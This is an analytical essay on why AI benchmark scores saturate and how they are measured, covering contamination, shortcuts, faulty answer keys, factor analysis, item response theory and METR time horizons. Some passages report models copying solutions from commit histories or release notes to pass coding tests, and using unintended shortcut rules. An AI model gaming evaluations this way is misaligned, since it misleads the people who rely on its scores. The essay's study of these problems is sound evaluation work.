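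The seven benchmarks in the first table don't show this. The six with an end date lasted, in order of release, about 110, 14, 20, 39, 10 and 14 months, and Humanity's Last Exam was still open after 20. Without the Winograd challenge there is no trend. GLUE lasted as long in 2018 and 2019 as FrontierMath's Tier 4 did in 2025 and 2026, but models now learn to do far more in that time. They reached the human level on short English exercises in GLUE's 14 months, and got most of the way through a set of mathematical research projects in Tier 4's.

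Seven cases prove little either way, especially as these benchmarks are famous partly because they were saturated. Benchmark popularity is also very uneven. Among the language datasets that entered Ott and colleagues' data in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. A list of well-known saturated benchmarks will come mostly from that group, where the most people are trying to raise the score, and will leave out benchmarks that haven't been saturated.

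A list of beaten benchmarks can also make it look as if benchmarks are being beaten faster than they used to be, even when they aren't. Suppose that ten benchmarks come out at the start of every year, and that one of them always lasts one year, another two, and so on up to ten. At the end of 2026, someone lists all the benchmarks that models have beaten. The list includes all ten from 2017, which lasted an average of 5.5 years, but only two from 2025, which lasted an average of 1.5. Benchmarks seem to be getting beaten almost four times as fast, but only because the 2025 benchmarks that will last longer aren't on the list yet.

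A fair test would take all the benchmarks from each year, including the forgotten ones, and count how many saturated within a fixed period, such as two years. The figures from Akhtar and colleagues come closest to this, and they hint at some acceleration. If 42.9% of benchmarks saturate within two years, and the rest go on saturating at the same rate, about 75% should be saturated after five, but the actual share among those older than five years was 54.5%. The older benchmarks may have saturated more slowly. But developers also tend to drop a benchmark from their reports once it stops separating their models, so many of the old ones that saturated quickly may be missing from the sample.

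## Why scores reach the ceiling, and why the score cannot say which cause was at work

At least five causes can bring a score to the ceiling or change where the ceiling is. The model may have gained the ability the test is meant to measure. Its developers may have trained it on material that resembles the test. Its training data may have contained the test items themselves. It may be using a shortcut. The answer key may also contain errors, which usually keep scores below 100%. Counting how many benchmarks have saturated, and how quickly, doesn't explain why their scores rose.

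All five can lead to the same score, but they predict different results if someone writes new items or alters the old ones.

| Cause | Effect on the score | On new items of the same kind | On altered items that need the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | Raises it | Holds | Holds |
| Training aimed at the test | Raises it | Holds | Falls |
| Contamination | Raises it | Falls | Falls |
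| Shortcut | Raises it | Holds if the new items have the same giveaway | Falls once the giveaway is gone |
| Faulty items | Usually caps it | Rises if the new items are sound | Rises if the altered items are sound |

### A real gain in the ability

A model can't copy the answer to a question that nobody has answered. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites two such cases from mathematics. One is a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the original hypothesis since 1859. The other is AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids.

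The other four causes can't account for results like these. There was no answer key to leak, and no question's wording gave the answer away. Practice on solved problems surely helped, as it helps human mathematicians, but those problems did not include the proof. A wrong stored answer could not distort the result, because Lean checks each step of the proof rather than comparing it with a stored one. So when models reached the top of FrontierMath in September 2026, it was partly because they had become better at mathematics than the test could measure.

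In a 2025 talk, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell quoted a group of AI scholars who warned against treating a high score on olympiad problems as expert-level mathematical reasoning. The proofs of 2026 have made that warning outdated for mathematics. But the scholars also mentioned common sense and adaptability, and a proof is weak evidence about either.

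A proof also shows only that a system succeeded at least once. To learn how often it succeeds, we need a list of attempts that includes the failures. FrontierMath Erdős is such a list, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on it. In mathematics, as with ARC puzzles, a system can check its attempts without penalty, which few other fields allow.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts were grouped in sets of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all four variants right on every repeat. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts partly for how surprising a failure would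 be, so the prompts are not a random sample of easy tasks. The results still show that a model that can prove theorems can't be assumed to count mugs reliably.

### Training aimed at the test

The winners of ARC's 2025 contest trained their model on puzzles resembling the contest's, and such practice also raises scores on hidden items. Mitchell uses the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" for working out an answer from the answers to similar questions.

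An almost pure case comes from an experiment with ConceptARC, a 2023 collection of ARC-style grid puzzles grouped by 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside". In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles of this kind. They tested eight general-purpose models that anyone can download and two specialised networks, VARC and TRM, which they had trained from scratch on generated puzzles.

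VARC got 17.6% of the test grids right, while Qwen3-32B, a general language model, got 10.5%. On "inside and outside" VARC even beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, by 38.5% to 33.8%. VARC has learned only from grids, so it can't read a sentence or add up a bill, and its lead disappears on any test in another format. Treating these scores as a measure of abstract reasoning would still mean ranking VARC above Qwen3-32B.

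This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in his writing on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control.

The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) argues that, with prize money and publicity at stake, AI labs will keep optimising until they reach the target score. One of its examples is Poetiq, a startup that reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in December 2025, about 15 points above the previous best. Its system ran GPT-5.2 in a refinement loop, and Poetiq said it had not trained the model for the task. When someone objected that the method might not transfer to real problems, the company replied that the puzzle solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was general. The score is consistent with both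 the objection and the reply.

Goodhart's law is easy to overstate, though, because practicing for a test can also build the ability being tested. Children can learn to add by preparing for an arithmetic exam. Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers probably raised benchmark scores and also helped with the open problems. How far the practice carries over therefore matters more than whether developers aimed at the test, and measuring that requires a test in a different form.

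### Contamination

If a model has seen a test's items, its score should fall on new ones that are equally hard, but matching the difficulty is not easy. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the company Scale AI, built a new test, GSM1k, to match GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. People wrote its roughly 1,200 problems without help from language models. The team matched these to the originals by the share of people who could solve them, the number of steps required and the size of the answers.

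Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families dropped at almost every size. The leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to produce the text of the original problems. Models with a higher likelihood tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation, but this likelihood explained only about a third of the variation in the drops (r² = 0.36). The rest could come from practice on similar problems or from chance.

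So contamination explained only a small part of the scores. Every model could solve many problems it could not have seen, which is also evidence of a real gain, though only in school arithmetic.

Nobody has published a matched rewrite of this kind for SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after engineers screened it for faulty problems, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons for stopping.

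To test whether models had memorized the problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three reproduced the official repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of its description and official repair. GPT-5 had the solutions and might have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the worst cases for leaks and then reviewed the examples it published by hand.

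This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but it can't show how much that raised their scores. A programmer who remembers reading about a bug may also have been able to fix it without that memory. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but doesn't say by how much.

### Shortcuts

Shortcuts can still work on new test items if the people who write the items keep leaving the same clues. The classic example comes from natural language inference, a type of test in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset released in 2015, paid online workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence for each of these three relations.

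In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the second sentence alone. The question makes no sense without the first sentence, so the classifier should have done no better than guessing, which is right about a third of the time. It got 67% on SNLI and 53% on MultiNLI, a more varied successor. The workers who wrote the second sentences had habits that the classifier could learn. They often used words like "nobody" or "no" to contradict a caption, and replaced details with general words like "outdoors" when writing something that followed from it.

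Gururangan and colleagues then looked at the SNLI items their classifier got wrong, where the clues were missing or misleading. On these, the best of three leading models scored about 73%, compared with about 87% on the full test. The models had evidently learned something besides the workers' habits, but the full-test score overstated how much. New items from the same workers would have had the same clues and produced the same inflated score.

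Mitchell's group looked for shortcuts more directly, by asking models to state the rules they were using. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 ConceptARC tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids as tables of colour numbers, ARC's usual form, and had to produce the output grid and describe the rule in words. The researchers sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that were wrong.

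In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. Its rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. A person looking at coloured shapes could not have thought of that rule, because colours on a screen have no numerical order.

At its best setting, o3 solved 77.1% of the tasks, compared with 73% for people in an earlier study. In a second condition, where the models could also run Python code, o3 solved 75.6%, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. That share was also about 27% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. So o3 gave the right grid and the intended rule on roughly 55% of the tasks.

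The true gap between people and o3 could be a good deal smaller than 20 points. About 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been shortcuts, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw pictures, so they had no colour numbers to exploit, and nobody has tested whether people would use them if they had them.

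Beger and colleagues also checked whether models used the rules they stated. In over 90% of the cases they examined, the grid followed from the stated rule, whether or not the grid was correct. Classifying the rules took judgement, but when four of the researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs agreed 85% of the time on average.

A shortcut that depends on colour numbers should fail if someone changes the numbering. Preliminary experiments by the same group suggest this happens on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, where the models seemed to have adapted to the standard numbers. All three models date from 2025, so the 27% is weak evidence about current ones, but ARC scores still come without any check of this kind.

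Another check is to test the same rule many times. Mondorf and colleagues generated ten test grids for each of their 1,600 puzzles, while ConceptARC has three. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the individual grids right, but no model got all ten right on even 24% of the puzzles. If a model had an independent 63.5% chance on every grid, it would get all ten right about 1% of the time. So the models often had a rule that worked every time. On many other puzzles, they must have had a rule that worked on only some grids, or a correct rule that they sometimes misapplied. With fewer test grids, more of those puzzles would have looked solved.

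### Faulty items

When a benchmark's stored answer is wrong, every model that answers the question correctly loses a point. Scores then level off below 100%, and readers may mistake the remaining gap for a lack of ability. Correcting the stored answers should raise scores, whereas removing contaminated questions or clues that give away the answer should lower them.

Selecting questions for difficulty can raise a test's error rate. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) kept only questions that leading models failed. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer attached, and that models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions but almost none of the faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly is marked wrong. That leaves 190 sound questions and about 50 faulty ones, so the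 error rate rises from 5% to about 21%.

The real numbers are similar. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, found that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The exam's organisers later checked a group of health-focused questions themselves and put the figure for that group at about 18%.

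In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and marked the other 689 as uncertain, usually because nobody available could settle them. More than 668 of the original questions were sound for scoring, since many of the corrections affected only the explanation, which doesn't count towards the score.

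The corrections raised the tested models' scores by about 7 to 10 points. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.35% to 43.3% overall, and from 14.44% to 52.48% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. These figures imply that the changed questions make up about 26% of the text-only exam. If the original answer key was wrong on all of them, a perfect test-taker would have scored only about 74%. The true ceiling was probably higher, because some corrections only fixed notation. Even so, the best score reported in September 2026, 65.0% on the original exam, may have been closer to the ceiling than it appeared.

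Zhai and colleagues, who work at the technology company Alibaba, used models' answers as evidence when looking for errors and proposing repairs, which is one reason for caution. A wrong stored answer that the models shared would have attracted less suspicion. Using models' answers in this way tends to raise their scores, although experts made the final decisions. Correcting the errors did not change the order of the top three models. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, now lists the original exam among its legacy tests.

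OpenAI's second reason for giving up SWE-bench Verified was that it contained faulty problems. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description did not include. Epoch AI also reviewed the benchmark and labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

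The 59.4% is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. If those were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best model at the time had 80.9%, and progress had slowed to six points in six months, which could easily have looked like a limit on what models can do.

The one use of impossible items is to expose contamination. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that a setting with this name had appeared in a later version of the software. Release notes, which programmers normally read for their work, gave away the answer here. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the test.

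OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken.

If broken tasks only rejected good solutions, no model could have reached 80.3%. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. Lax tests were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. But a model that passed every sound task and every lax one would still score only about 75% to 77%, so the top model must also have passed some tasks with unreasonable tests or misleading instructions. It may have guessed what the testers wanted or already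 known the answer. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. The final 80.3% could therefore reflect a combination of better programming, faults that lowered the score, faults that raised it, and copied solutions.

### Three models that score 80

We can tell little from a score alone about why a model got it. For example, three models might each score 80 on a test of 100 items, 20 of which have wrong answers in the answer key.

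The first can solve any problem of this kind. It gets the 80 sound items right, but its correct answers to the other 20 are marked wrong. The second can solve half of them, which gives it 40 of the sound items, and it has memorised the stored answers to another 40. The third can't solve any, but it uses a habit of the item writers that gives away the stored answer 80% of the time.

On a new test with no errors, the first model scores 100 and the second scores 50. The third scores 80 again if the same people wrote the new items, but does no better than guessing if other people wrote them without the habit. So a new test identifies the second model, but the third might still look better than the second. To identify the third model, someone has to suspect the habit and write items without it.

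Finding out why a score is high can take very little theory. Gururangan and colleagues needed only the idea that workers' wording might give the answers away, but they could not have got that idea from the score, however precise it was.

### Checks borrowed from the study of infants and animals

Psychologists who study infants and animals can't ask them how they solve a task, so they have had to become good at testing possible explanations. Mitchell draws six principles from their work.

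One precaution is to avoid reading human traits into whatever is being tested. A monkey that seems to smile is showing terror, and a model's fluent answers can mislead testers in the same way.

Testers should also vary the items in ways that wouldn't trouble someone who has the ability. In a 2023 study, GPT-3 did well on puzzles such as "If 'abc' changes to 'abd', what should 'pqrs' change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis then gave people and several GPT models the same kind of puzzle with the alphabet reordered or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse, as one would expect if their earlier success came from training on the usual format or memory of the usual alphabet.

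Another principle is to investigate how the system gets its answers, both by asking it for the rule and by looking inside the model. Mondorf and colleagues examined how models represent grid puzzles internally and found that the puzzles cluster mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them. They cluster much less by the concepts ConceptARC was designed around, such as "inside and outside". This suggests that the models form abstractions, but not quite the ones the test's categories are based on.

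Mitchell also asks testers to separate performance from competence, meaning what a test-taker does from what it is able to do. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Later researchers argued that the babies may know this but forget the toy or fail to coordinate the reach. Beger and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave the models pictures instead of numbers. With code tools, o3 produced the right grid for only 29.2% of the tasks but stated the intended rule for 40.0%, and it often got the size of the grid wrong. The score overstated o3's grasp of the concepts when the tasks were given as numbers and understated it when they were given as pictures.

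Errors deserve as much attention as successes, and so do results that disappoint the experimenter. In one study, GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text than when it was a likely one, even though the tasks were otherwise equivalent. An overall percentage correct would have hidden this pattern, which reflects how the model learned.

Mitchell gives most weight to being sceptical of one's own explanation and testing it with control experiments. In a 2007 study, babies watched a puppet show in which a circle tried to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the babies then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012 another group noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scene. When it bounced in the hindering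 scene instead, babies preferred the hinderer, and when it bounced in both, they had no preference. The first group replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows had made the circle's goal harder to recognise. In 2024 a study in 37 laboratories, with many more babies, found no significant preference for the helper. The original researchers had also run controls, including one for a preference for upward movement, but had not thought to test for bouncing.

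## Inferring a general ability from the pattern of scores

Controls like these examine one test at a time. Researchers can also give many tests to many test-takers and see which scores rise and fall together. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in classics also tended to do well in French, English and mathematics. He inferred that one general ability, which he called g, contributed to all of them.

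Researchers now do the same with AI systems. They use the pattern of scores to infer a latent ability, which is one they can't observe directly, so they don't have to define intelligence first. This seems to answer the critics, since researchers would then derive from the data the construct that theorists could not agree on.

### Factor analysis with four tests

Suppose several hundred language models take four tests, and their scores correlate as in this invented table. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

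| | Mathematics | Programming | Reading | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Programming | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Reading | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Translation | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

In factor analysis, a researcher tries to explain such a table with a few latent quantities, called factors. With one factor, the equation is the one that Sühr and colleagues use for human tests, in which each score is the latent trait times a loading, plus noise. If the noise in one test has nothing to do with the noise in another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

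r_ij = λ_i · λ_j

Three correlations are then enough to find a loading. For mathematics (M), with programming (P) and reading (R),

λ_M² = (r_MP · r_MR) / r_PR = (0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81

so the loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for programming, 0.7 for reading and 0.6 for translation. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. Here the squares average 57.5%, which is the "variance explained" that studies report.

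The one-factor explanation could have failed, because the table has six correlations and the model has only four loadings. Calculating λ_M² from programming and translation, or from reading and translation, also gives 0.81. If reading and translation correlated at 0.70 instead of 0.42, the calculation from those two would give 0.49. One factor could not explain that table, and the researcher would probably add a second one for language. In real data the calculations never agree exactly, so a computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the whole table.

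### What the studies of language models found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this kind on language models. It used the published scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variation. It named the factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning, based on the tasks with the highest loadings on each.

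Burnell and colleagues concluded that more than one factor underlies the capabilities of language models. Their best evidence is that models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50).

Twenty-nine models are very few for 27 tasks, and 17 of them came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The factor model scored 0.70 on a standard index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, produced much the same three groups. The groups' labels describe the tests in them only loosely. Tests of social bias and of common falsehoods loaded heavily on "reasoning", while questions from the American law school admission test, which the researchers had classed as reasoning, loaded on it only moderately.

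*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a larger study by Ilić and Gignac, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). They took 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They expected the scores to group according to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, but no statistical model based on it fitted acceptably, whereas a two-factor model did. Every test loaded heavily on the first factor, with an average loading of 0.81. This factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, and Ilić and Gignac called it "artificial general ability". The second factor combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

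The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Burnell's three factors correlate with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so one could place a weak general factor above them. The number of factors a study finds also depends on which tests it includes. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of raw text prediction, and these formed a separate factor.

A general factor in language models might reflect little more than their size. Developers decide how many parameters a model has, which has no equivalent in people, and bigger models do better on most tests. *Quantifying construct validity* argues that the general factor often stands in for scale. But size accounted for only a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor and about half of that in Burnell's comprehension factor (a correlation of 0.70, squared). The number of parameters is also a crude measure of scale,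 since it ignores how much text a model was trained on.

The thesis proposes a statistical model with an extra step, in which an AI model's size affects several abilities, and those abilities, plus measurement error, produce its scores. On results from the same leaderboard, this removed the dominant factor, fitted better than ordinary factor analysis, and predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than a rival method. The thesis also raises a problem that this approach doesn't solve, which is that nobody knows what population the AI models represent. Companies may release only the ones that tested well, and AI models change from year to year much faster than people do.

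### From percentages to a scale of ability

A factor analyst treats each test score as a measurement that goes up in step with the ability. This can't be right near the ceiling, where a model may improve and its score hardly move. Psychologists who design exams deal with this through item response theory, which gives the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

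C is the test-taker's ability, D is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates test-takers above its level from those below. If C = 2, D = 1 and a = 1, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If a is 3 instead, the probability rises to 95%. If C equals D, it is 50%.

On this scale, the same gain in percentage points requires a much larger increase in C near 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 52% takes an increase of 0.08 (for a = 1), while going from 96% to 98% takes 0.71, about nine times as much.

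The formula also shows how saturation destroys information. The information that one item gives about C is

I = a² · P(1 − P)

which is largest when P is one half. With a = 1, an item that a model solves half the time carries 0.25 units. One that it solves 98% of the time carries 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, about 8% as much, so it takes about 13 of the easy items to learn what one well-matched item would show. The standard error of C is 1/√(total information). For a hundred well-matched items it is 0.2, and for a hundred easy ones it is 0.71.

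Items that a model solves 2% of the time are just as uninformative. In late 2024, when the best model scored 2%, FrontierMath therefore distinguished between models almost as poorly as its top tier did once models had solved nearly all of it.

In practice, the range of possible scores is narrower than 0% to 100%. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, and the newsletter Understanding AI puts the highest honest score at about 93% because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. For another benchmark, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* corrects for both limits by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the distance between the guessing rate and the ceiling. Applied to MMLU, the correction turns GPT-4.1's 90.2% into (90.2 − 25)/(93 − 25), or 96%. GPT-4.1 had less than three raw points left to gain, rather than the ten or so that its uncorrected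 score suggests.

### One scale for many benchmarks

If every benchmark covers only part of the range, researchers can join several together. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) apply the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. They estimate one capability, C, for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

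Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and a hard one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. A newer model scores 88% there, so its capability is 2. The newer model also scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. If a third model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its capability is 3. We can now compare the first and third models even though they have no test in common.

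Ho and colleagues estimated all the parameters at once from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Because only differences between C and D affect the predictions, they had to choose a zero point for the scale, and they set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a large benchmark modelled on the Winograd challenge. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated ability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

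A single number predicted the scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Some Claude models did better than predicted on programming and worse on a test with images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite a related analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that two components explained most of the variation. The first was roughly the general capability, and the second, which he called "Claudiness", was strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics.

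The index inherits the faults of its benchmarks, including wrong answer keys, and depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight without adding any data. Ho and colleagues also warned that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks were probably too high, because few models had done well on them. They gave FrontierMath's Tier 4 as an example of a very hard benchmark, and models saturated it within a year.

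The scale for ability is a choice. If we write c for e^C and d for e^D, the formula with a slope of 1 becomes P = c/(c + d). This predicts the same scores, but a steady gain of 0.55 a year in C is growth of 73% a year in c. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether ability is growing linearly or exponentially. The scores are much stronger evidence for the ranking of the models than for the distances between them.

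People still use the index to measure speed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, found that Anthropic's progress on the index had roughly doubled in pace since October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Progress probably did speed up, since other measures agree, but "twice as fast" is true only on the chosen scale. When Ho and colleagues tried their method for detecting acceleration on simulated data that had none, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time.

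### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR's own measure, which it introduced in March 2025, uses a more familiar unit, time. Its researchers pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each task takes. They then give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve of its success rate against the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

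This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. If H is the horizon and t is the time that a task takes people,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂H − log₂t)))

where β is the slope. Take a model with a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 0.6. It would succeed on 86% of one-hour tasks and 14% of 64-hour tasks. To find tasks that it completes 80% of the time, we would have to go down to about 1.6 hours. A horizon of 8 hours thus doesn't mean that the model can reliably do a day's work, or that it works for 8 hours.

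The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. Ho and colleagues had found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, so the two measures largely agree about which models are better.

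METR needed new tasks because the old ones were becoming less useful for measuring more capable models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the original tasks mostly took people 8 hours or less. A model with a 27-hour time horizon would pass nearly all of them, and its few failures might reflect faults in the tasks more than the model's limits.

Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time. This could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would also go from 32 hours to 64 before the specialists finished.

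The other difficulty is that many important tasks can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that METR tried. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. So a horizon of 27 hours applies to work like METR's checkable tasks, and we can't assume it also applies to choosing a research direction.

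METR's short and long tasks also differ in more than length. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, written shortly before GPT-5 came out in 2025, objects that the short tasks tend to be simple, such as a web search, while the long ones need specialised knowledge of machine learning. A test of persistence alone would have to vary only length. The objection is fair if the horizon is read as a measure of persistence, but less damaging if it is read as a measure of general usefulness in software.

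### A common factor without a common ability

Both the index and the horizon give each model one number. A single number can predict many scores without a single ability producing them. In 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern of correlations Spearman had found between tests could arise even if there were no general ability.

Thomson imagined a mind as a large number of small, independent elements, which he called bonds. Each test uses a random selection of them. Two tests correlate because their selections overlap, and a test that uses more bonds overlaps more with all the others. If one test uses a share p of the bonds and another uses a share q, their expected correlation is √(p·q).

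We can reproduce the table of four tests by giving each model 10,000 bonds with unrelated strengths and letting mathematics use 81% of them, programming 64%, reading 49% and translation 36%. The expected correlation between mathematics and programming is √(0.81 × 0.64), or 0.72, and the other five also match the table exactly. A factor analysis would find one factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, although it corresponds only to an average over thousands of unrelated parts inside the models.

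In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A larger vocabulary helps a child follow an argument, and better reasoning helps the child guess what a new word means. In a version with two abilities, growth stops when

x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

where K₁ and K₂ are the levels the abilities would reach alone, and m is the strength of the help. Let m be 0.3. A child with K₁ = K₂ = 10 ends up at 14.3 on both abilities. A child with K₁ = 10 and K₂ = 20 reaches 17.6 on the first and 25.3 on the second, so the first ability is higher only because the second one helped it. Even if K₁ and K₂ are unrelated across children and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 2m/(1 + m²), or 0.55.

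Both explanations are plausible for language models. A larger training run strengthens thousands of separate skills at once, and every benchmark uses some of them, much as Thomson described. Training on code may also help a model reason, which would be an example of mutualism. The correlations alone therefore can't show that a benchmark meets Borsboom's standard for a valid test.

A common reply is that a number only needs to predict results well, whether it represents an ability or an average. *Quantifying construct validity* describes a 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues, who extracted three components from the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. They used these components to predict how stronger models would do on harder tasks, and the predictions were more accurate than those based on the models' size or training computation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*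 (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods, some of which first predict the main component of the scores and then use it to predict results on agent tasks.

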